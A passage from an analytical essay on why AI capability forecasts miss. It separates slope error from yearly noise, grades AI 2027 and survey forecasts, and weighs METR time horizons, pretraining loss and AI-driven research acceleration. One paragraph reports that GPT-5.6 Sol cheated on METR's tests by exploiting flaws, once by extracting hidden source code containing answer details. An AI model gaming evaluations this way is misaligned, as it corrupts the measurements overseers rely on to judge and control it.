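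If the link between speed and volatility holds at AI's pace, yearly noise should be about 0.8 doublings by the logarithmic fit or 1.3 by the straight-line fit. METR's two recent yearly growth rates, 2.2 and 2.9 doublings, differ by less than noise of that size would usually produce. But two years are weak evidence, and the American population record shows that even three calm decades can be misleading.

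Even the lower figure has a large effect on dates. At 1.7 doublings a year, a milestone 8.5 doublings away should take five years. With noise of 0.8 doublings, six years of past data and the spillover of 0.63, a rough calculation gives an 80% range of about three to nine years. METR's 2025 forecast for a similar wait had an 80% range about two years wide, mostly because of measurement error. The wider range is what Farmer and Lafond's record would imply if AI were an ordinary technology that improved very fast. It isn't a published forecast, and it extends the relationship beyond the speeds they studied.

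The split between slope error and yearly noise is harder to estimate from other fields than the total error is. For a slope estimated from six yearly changes, sampling error alone gives a κ of 1/7, and the hindcasts don't clearly require a larger value. But the hindcasts left out technologies whose improvement didn't last, and forecasters don't yet know whether AI will be one of them. So 1/7 is better used as a lower limit for κ than as a best estimate.

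## What the record of AI forecasts shows

AI forecasters have published several graded records of their forecasts in the past year. Most cover many questions but only a year or so of progress, so they are better evidence of the size of the errors than of their kind. Slope error would make a single forecast's misses grow in proportion to the lead time. It would also cause the misses on different measures to all be in the same direction if the forecaster had misjudged AI progress as a whole.

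### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

The most thoroughly graded forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the course of AI through 2027, with dated figures for measures such as benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 for the arrival of human-level AI because they considered it the single most likely year. Their median dates were somewhat later, so even by their own forecasts, events would probably happen a little later than in the scenario.

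*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with events using a pace multiplier, the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. A multiplier of 50% means that progress has gone half as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rise from $300 billion at publication to $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, taking more than twice as long as predicted, so the multiplier for valuation was 44%.

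The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026. A note added in July raised it to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% and used 75% to calculate new dates.

In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 28, which moves the date to mid-2027. At 65%, they become 32, which moves it to late 2027.

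This arithmetic treats the whole shortfall as slope error, because it assumes that progress will keep falling behind at the same rate. At a 65% pace, the world was about three months behind the scenario by the end of 2025. If that gap were yearly noise, it would still be about three months in 2027, and coding automation would arrive that spring. The grading measures only the size of the gap, so it can't be used to determine which assumption is right. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the simple conversion with an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, which moved the dates later still.

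### What goes into the 65%

The February figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the categories because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, rather than about the amount itself. That is a reasonable choice, but it can move the forecast by almost a year. By the same conversion, 84% puts coding automation around May 2027 and 58% puts it around April 2028.

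The individual measures differed far more than the averages:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the group's own 2025 model. It grew at only 66% of the pace on the graph the group had originally published, which contained an error.
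- OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The lowest grade was 17%, for how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained this grade in comments on the blog Second Thoughts. By early 2026 they thought the speedup had been smaller in April 2025 than they had assumed when writing the scenario, but had since grown at close to the pace they expected. A pace multiplier doesn't distinguish a wrong starting level from a wrong slope, so here an error in the starting level looks like a very large slope error. An error in the starting level would delay a milestone by a fixed amount, whereas growth at 17% of the expected pace would make the wait almost six times as long.

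The rise from 65% to 75% is also hard to interpret because the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, changed what it was grading. If the two figures were comparable, progress between the gradings would have run at about 85% of the scenario's pace, and the shortfall would have been shrinking. But by August the group had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and it graded the research speedup separately for public and internal models. The largest miss in August was on public concern about AI. In the discussion below *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters conceded that this might not belong in the calculation, because public awareness does not affect how fast AI improves.

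Other graders have reached different answers. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, a pace of roughly 85%. Naam compared the scenario's 80% horizon with the lengths of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, and found the horizon more than 110 times too long at both companies. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and real work, and so from the choice of milestone rather than the slope.

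The direction of the error has since changed on one important measure. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used estimates from METR to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That is five months ahead of the scenario, on a quantity closely related to the one graded at 17% in February. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November, and they have since moved their milestone dates earlier. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

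### Errors that point in different directions

A scenario represents the views of a few people. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked a larger group to forecast the values of a set of measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants, whom the AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They expected fast progress, and half thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. About three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

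The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting scores include o3's scores, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Epoch AI did not produce the last column, which works like a pace multiplier.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain as a share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
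| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

The last column averages 115%, so progress was slightly faster than the forecasters expected. But results on the five benchmarks vary so widely that the average could easily be this high even if the forecasters had judged the overall pace correctly.

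The close match on FrontierMath is partly luck, because forecasts made before and after o3 had opposite errors that nearly cancelled when Epoch AI pooled them. The median forecast made before o3, when the best score was 2%, was about 30% below the eventual outcome. The median forecast made after o3 was about 10% too high.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Some of this error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The correct baseline for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters multiplied the survey's baseline by the growth they expected, the median forecast implies that they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, while it actually grew about 4.8-fold from the correct baseline. On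 that assumption, the outdated baseline explains almost half of the miss, measured in doublings, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which is the only part of the error that would repeat in later years.

The same people expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Their forecasts were too low for revenue and cybersecurity and too high for software problems and public concern. A single slope error shared by all measures would not produce errors in both directions. Each measure could still have its own slope error, but one year of results can't separate that from yearly noise.

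Cotra placed third of the 421 in the same survey. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports overestimating almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, so her benchmark errors did share a direction. But she too was far too low on revenue, predicting about $17 billion. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical value.

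The survey also let people give 80% ranges. For every question except revenue, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the outcome. For revenue, only 58% did. The average over the seven questions was about 77%, so the ranges were about the right width for a forecast of roughly one year. But a forecaster can be well calibrated at one year with any value of κ, so the same people's five-year ranges might be far too narrow.

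### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

The table compares Cotra's next set of forecasts, from January 2026, with later figures to show how several measures can turn out in the same year.

| Measure | Level in January 2026 | Median for end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About a work week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given | 166 |
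| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion | $100 billion by July, without xAI |

Cotra's horizon forecast was the first to look wrong. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, the measured horizon had gone through more than half of the doublings that Cotra expected by the end of the year. Writing again on Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She relied on METR's estimate and on the model's results on the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, 14 of which it had solved at least once.

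In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information about METR's November update and writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has reached the 80th percentile of her January forecast. That is 0.7 doublings above her January median and 1.3 doublings below her revised guess. So her revision, which followed one striking measurement, currently looks further off than the forecast it replaced. This could still change, because the year has a few weeks left and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models.

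The outcome is also harder to define than it was in January. METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models, and the long tasks that Kinniment and colleagues have since added make the series less comparable with the one she was forecasting. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon also depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, so a forecast can look good or bad depending on how those runs are scored. In one case the model had extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

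The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, has been much closer to Cotra's expectations. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 12 of the 15 points Cotra had predicted for the year. Cotra's forecasts for the same year, judged partly on the same model, were therefore too low on one measure of general progress and about right on another.

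Her forecasts also missed in different directions, too high on most benchmarks for 2025 and too low on the horizon for 2026. That might suggest yearly noise, but she chose a new starting point and growth rate for each forecast. To see whether a slope error repeats, a grader has to follow one forecast, with its original slope, for several years.

### Why many questions give little evidence about the slope

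It is tempting to treat a record of 15 predictions, or 421 forecasters, as a large sample. For the split between slope error and yearly noise, it is closer to a sample of one. To see why, suppose that the error on question i after one year has three parts:

error(i) = η + δ + ε(i).

As in Alho's model, η is the slope error and δ is the yearly noise, but here both are shared by all the questions. The new term, ε(i), belongs to one question alone. The average error over N questions has variance

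var(η) + var(δ) + var(ε)/N.

Asking more questions shrinks only the last term. With enough questions, a grader can estimate η + δ for that year very precisely, but still can't tell how much of it will recur the next year. Adding forecasters doesn't help either, because their forecasts are all graded against the same outcome.

Correlated questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If, for illustration, the errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.3, the 15 predictions graded for AI 2027 would provide about as much information as three independent ones, and a thousand such predictions would provide hardly any more.

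A longer series of yearly forecasts doesn't solve this if each forecast looks only one year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That period is longer than METR's series, but each prediction covered only about twelve months, and the grades don't record the size of the errors.

### Forecasts with more than one lead time

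A few AI forecasts, including AI 2027, give figures for several dates. Revenue is probably AI 2027's best measure for comparing errors across dates because it has no ceiling. At the end of 2025, the leading company's revenue was 0.15 doublings above the scenario. For September 2026, the scenario's figure was $38 billion, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion, which is 0.77 doublings above. The lead time had roughly doubled, and the error was five times as large. A constant slope error would only have doubled the error, and yearly noise would typically have increased it by less. One company's growth over nine months is too little data to estimate either one, but comparing a forecast's errors at different lead times is the right kind of test.

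Expert panels are more promising. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Some of its questions cover more than one year. In October 2026, Todd, a panel member, reviewed its forecasts and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Most panellists expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had passed that level by July.

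These errors mostly go in the same direction, opposite to AI 2027's during the same period. Slope error depends on the slope a forecaster chooses to extend, so two forecasts can be wrong in opposite directions about the same period. Todd also attributes his errors to the slope. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. On METR's original tasks, the two trends were about 1.9 and 3.3 doublings a year. A forecast halfway between them would have fallen 0.7 doublings further behind in every year that the faster trend lasted.

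The panel's benchmark questions are less useful for measuring how errors grow, because any benchmark with a maximum score will make long forecasts look better than short ones once AI gets close to the maximum. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and the best score was already 94% by September 2026. His error for 2026 is at least 62 percentage points, but his error for 2030 can be at most 3 points if the score doesn't fall below 94%.

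Long forecasts that graders can already check are also a biased sample. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the forecast was almost three decades too late, and graders can already tell only because the event came early. If the researchers were too optimistic about another milestone they dated to 2054, nobody will find out until then. Early records of long forecasts will therefore contain too many underestimates of AI progress, even if forecasters are equally likely to be wrong in either direction.

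A forecast of AI's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning shows the same effect. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon for such problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, so one model passed the first prediction, and perhaps the second, within months. Forecasts at two lead times would normally help to separate slope error from yearly noise, but here both comparisons rest on a single jump, which either a wrong slope or one extraordinary year could explain.

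The clearest example of slope error is Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, which projected spending, the price of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that her projections of spending and prices were close, but that algorithms had improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. That gap of 1.2 doublings a year grows to a factor of about 65 over five years. She had taken the 30% figure mainly from one study of an easy, well-studied task, where progress was slower than at the frontier, so more years of data on the same task would not have corrected the error.

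The grade given to a longer-range forecast can depend heavily on when someone checks it, as AI revenue shows. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* checks a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year. Using figures from spring 2026, it found revenue well below that level, at $60 billion on the most generous count. By July, according to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion.

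No published study appears to have used any of these records to estimate how much forecast error comes from slope error and how much from yearly noise. The grading of AI 2027 comes closest, but it reports one average pace for each grading, and the set of predictions changes from one grading to the next. An estimate would need forecasts that state a level for several dates, on measures without a ceiling. Graders would also need to keep the original questions and record every error in doublings. LEAP could provide some of this, but it won't have five-year errors until about 2030.

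## When the slope itself changes

The model of slope error and yearly noise assumes that a trend has one true slope that stays the same until the milestone, even if the forecaster estimates it wrongly. New training methods, a shortage of chips or AI systems that help with AI research could all change the slope before then.

A trend break is a lasting change in the true slope at a particular date, such as a rise from 2 doublings a year to 3. One fast year followed by a return to the old pace is yearly noise. A slope can also drift, moving up or down a little each year, with each change lasting. If the slope keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential and the trend curves upward even on a logarithmic scale.

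### How a drifting slope adds up

Suppose the slope changes each year by an independent random amount with variance q. A change in the first year of an h-year forecast affects growth in all h years, so it moves the final level by h times its own size. A change in the second year moves the level by h − 1 times its size, and a change in the last year counts only once. The variances add up to

q[h² + (h−1)² + … + 1] = qh(h+1)(2h+1)/6,

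which is roughly qh³/3 at long lead times. If the slope drifts continuously instead of once a year, the extra variance is exactly qh³/3. With a for the variance of the slope error and b for the variance of one year's noise, as before, the full variance is

bh + ah² + qh³/3.

The National Research Council's panel put a term in h³ into its population forecasts for the same reason.

The table adds drift to the running example with κ = 0.5. The slope starts at an average of 3 doublings a year and typically changes by an illustrative 0.3 over a year.

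| Lead time | Standard deviation without drift (doublings) | Standard deviation with drift (doublings) | Drift's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 5 years | 3.5 | 4.0 | 24% |
| 10 years | 6.7 | 8.6 | 40% |
| 20 years | 13.0 | 20.3 | 59% |

This drift would be hard to detect in one-year forecasts, but it becomes the largest source of error at long lead times. It moves the late end of the 80% range from 7.0 years to about 7.7 for a milestone 15 doublings away, and from 13.9 years to about 17 for one 30 doublings away. The early ends move by only a few months.

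Rare breaks in the slope can produce the same variance as steady drift. Here, breaks that occur about once a decade, with a typical size of 0.95 doublings a year, would do this. About 60% of five-year periods would contain no break, so a forecaster who ignored breaks would usually look well calibrated but would occasionally be very wrong.

Drift also limits how much old data can help. The average growth over the last m years describes the slope during those years, which may no longer be the slope today. The variance of the estimate becomes

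b/m + qm/3.

As the record gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. In the example, the best length is 3.7 years. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts kept improving as the window grew from 12 years to 16. In this model, that means the slope typically changed each year by less than an eighth of the yearly noise, whereas the example assumes it changes by nearly half. So choosing between METR's whole record and its latest two or three years partly means guessing how much faster AI's slope drifts than the slopes of other technologies.

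Random drift in the slope widens the range of dates in both directions, whereas acceleration moves the central date earlier. If a slope of 3 doublings a year rises steadily by 0.3 each year, a milestone 15 doublings away arrives after 4.1 years instead of 5, and one 30 doublings away arrives after 7.3 years instead of 10. A straight-line forecast would put both dates too late, and the error would be a larger share of the wait for the more distant milestone.

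### Four curves through the same data

The January 2026 note for METR gives a reason to expect acceleration eventually. An AI that could do any task a human can would have an infinite time horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. But there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be, and according to the note, one timeline model's date for automated coding can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on that strength.

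In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss tested how much can be learned about the shape of the trend from METR's results. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random amount.

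Moss then fitted four curves to ability over time: a line, whose slope is constant; a quadratic, whose slope rises steadily; a power law, which can bend either way; and a saturating curve, which levels off. The four gave very different dates, even though they fitted about equally well and their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points.

| Curve | One-month horizon: mean (95% range) | 125-year horizon: mean (95% range) |
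|---|---|---|
| Line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never arrives | Almost never arrives |

The mean dates from the line and the quadratic are ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. The gap grows because the about 10.5 doublings between those horizons take 46 months on the line and 25 on the quadratic. The line's 95% range for the 125-year horizon is only 28 months wide and excludes the mean dates from both accelerating curves. Publishing that range alone would leave out the larger uncertainty, which is the choice of curve.

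Moss warned that even the range for each curve is too narrow, because he treated the human times as exact. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, but the data barely changed his prior estimate of that date. The power-law fit was evidence against growth slower than exponential, but the saturating curve fit equally well, so a later slowdown is still possible.

Moss's line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate for models since 2023. It still reaches the one-month mark a year later than a line with the same slope that starts from Claude Opus 4.5. The difference therefore comes from the starting level, probably because Moss's line passes through models that are typical for their release dates, and the best models lie above it.

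In his results for 80% success, measuring success on a random task of a given length, instead of one of average difficulty for that length, lowers the horizon. This delays both milestones by 20 months on the line but by only 10 or 11 on the quadratic, because growth on the quadratic is faster by then. METR staff disputed the size of this gap in level, and one of METR's statisticians got considerably longer 80% horizons from a similar model.

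Moss had used only the models in METR's January 2026 update. METR staff replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of his curves would probably fit the early years badly. They guessed that a line, or a power law that accelerates slightly, would do best over the whole period. Moss then repeated the analysis with all the data. The four scores were even closer, within about 3 points, but including the models released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet created a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. He still preferred the newer data for forecasting.

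Moss wanted to fit two straight lines joined at a bend, but left this out because the computation took too long. Korenblit, a data science student who replied to the post, later fitted this model and found a bend in early 2024, with a slope after it more than seven times the slope before. Korenblit compared the bent line with a straight one by stacking, which divides the weight between two models so that their combined predictions of results left out of the fit are as good as possible. The bent line got 64% of the weight.

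That isn't a 64% probability that the trend broke, and Korenblit called it a lean rather than a clear win, since the two fitted almost equally well. Even a sevenfold change in slope is hard to confirm here, probably because so few models date from before 2024, which leaves the earlier slope poorly known.

### Reading a run of fast years

Suppose a capability measure grows by an average of 1.5 doublings a year for five years and then by 3 a year for two. Whether this looks like a break in the trend depends on the size of the yearly noise. Other technologies suggest noise of 0.8 doublings for a trend as fast as METR's, which would put the two averages 2.2 standard deviations apart. If the noise is 0.4 doublings, they are 4.5 standard deviations apart.

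A difference of two standard deviations is the usual standard for a break whose date was known in advance. Forecasters usually choose the date after seeing the data, and with six possible dates to choose from, the standard should rise to about 2.6. The noisier series therefore falls short. Two more years at 3 doublings would bring it to 2.8, just enough. (These figures are illustrative calculations, and they treat the size of the noise as known, which it isn't.)

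A better test uses years other than those that suggested the break. Kwa and colleagues suspected a faster pace in 2024 from only six models, and by METR's January 2026 update there was another year of results. If 2024 had been a lucky year, growth should have fallen back towards the old average. *METR Time Horizons* reports instead that the horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, roughly twice the original pace. This makes pure noise less likely, although the result would look the same if 2025 was also a lucky year or if some of the luck from 2024 carried over.

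Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a similar test to eight kinds of curve. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Three of the four measures it examined had accelerated since 2023: METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor for these three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

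The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. This may be because developers have not trained models for these conditions, or because only a year of data predates reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and training by trial and error works well. These measures also cover many of the same models, so they are not three independent confirmations.

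Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and a six-month test can't show which will be right in five years. Growth stays at the new pace after a break but keeps getting faster under acceleration. If the slope increases each year by 0.3 doublings per year and the yearly noise is 0.8 doublings, the gap between an accelerating curve and a straight line takes about five years to reach twice the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. With yearly noise of 0.4 doublings, it takes about three years.

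Better measurement of existing models could help before new models arrive. Most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated human times, and METR acknowledged in its January note that a consistent error in those estimates could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Timing people on more of these tasks would check for such an error. Forecasters can also look at other developers and at the inputs to research, where luck, a new training method and AI-assisted research should produce different patterns.

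### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a new kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better prediction. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next.

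*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's current test text. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct next fragment a probability of 37%, and the 0.76 model assigned it 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked for a change in slope in these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The data give the loss of 13 models on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The analysis fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The fit was best when the lines joined in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

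The loss fell unevenly during the slow period, however. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, within about a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's newer models back to the level GPT-4.5 had already reached.

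The LessWrong user gw proposes an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default hypothesis and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. If so, the recent fast progress made up for earlier slow progress, and the average over the whole period predicts future progress better than the slope since February.

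That average is about 0.06 a year, from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026. The choice makes a large difference to dates. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, the middle of that window is five months away at the recent pace, 14 months away at the average pace and more than three years away at the pace before 2026. (These are simple extrapolations, not OpenAI's forecasts.)

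The data can't rule out yearly noise. They contain two bursts of progress separated by a long flat stretch, and two bursts are too few to estimate how often they occur. The factor of seven is also large partly because the earlier slope is so small. If that slope had been 0.04 instead of 0.022, still a slow decline, the recent pace would have been four times the earlier one.

The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how models divide text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models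 improve 52%* found little sign of this problem in 19 models with downloadable weights, whose results were much the same on code and on web text.

The same study shows that capability also rises through improvements after pretraining, so a sevenfold change in the loss does not mean a sevenfold change in capability. Among models with the same loss, these improvements raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. At OpenAI they must have accounted for nearly all the progress from 2023 to late 2025, when capability rose quickly and the loss barely moved. The loss is therefore better treated as one cause of the capability trend than as a substitute for it.

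A second company's record could help distinguish a general change from one caused by OpenAI's own troubles. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. If several developers' curves steepened together, a failed scale-up at one of them would not be enough to explain the change.

### Why the slope might keep rising

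AI-driven research is the most discussed reason to expect acceleration. Better AI does more of the work of AI research, which produces better AI sooner. If this feedback loop is strong enough, the slope rises for as long as the loop operates.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at this loop so far. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

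The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A jump in level could explain part of the apparent change in slope. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the points also fit well with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump alone. If a jump did contribute, that part of the change will not recur, and a forecaster who extends the full doubling of the slope will predict distant milestones too early.

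Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's slope increased once, for the same reason as OpenAI's but later. The blogger nostalgebraist compares each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry's best scores did not speed up twice. If training for reasoning caused both increases, each company has had its one increase, and the data so far don't imply another. AI-driven research, by contrast, should make the slope rise again at both companies.

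These explanations lead to very different forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the trend instead had a single break that is now complete, distant milestones would still be years away.

### Why it might fall

Computing power is the main proposed limit on the loop. Forethought, a research organisation, examined two obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. Forethought concluded that both would slow progress but might not prevent the explosion, because better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past.

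According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while the growth of computing power did not speed up. This counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover or use them without bigger training runs. Davidson sees the results as evidence that acceleration will continue, but still considers either outcome possible.

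A limit on computing power could also lower the slope directly. Past trends include years of rapidly growing spending on chips, and spending can't keep multiplying forever. In the running example, if growth fell from 3 doublings a year to 2 after three years, a milestone 15 doublings away would arrive after six years instead of five, and one 30 doublings away would arrive after 13.5 years instead of ten. A milestone 6 doublings away would still arrive after two years, before the slowdown began.

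## How published AI timeline models treat the two errors

Most timeline models get their date ranges by simulation. The forecaster gives each uncertain input a range. A program draws one value from each range, works out when AI reaches the milestone, and repeats this thousands of times. A growth rate drawn once per run represents slope error, and random shocks drawn separately for each year represent yearly noise.

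The time-horizon model behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Model that replaced it, and a much smaller model by METR's Thomas Kwa all draw their growth parameters once, keep them for the whole run, and add no yearly shock. In Alho's terms, they set κ to 1, although none of their write-ups divides the uncertainty this way.

### The model behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to date the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for that job. These were the inputs:

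| Input | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | None (the same in every run) |
| Horizon needed, according to Lifland | 10 working years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
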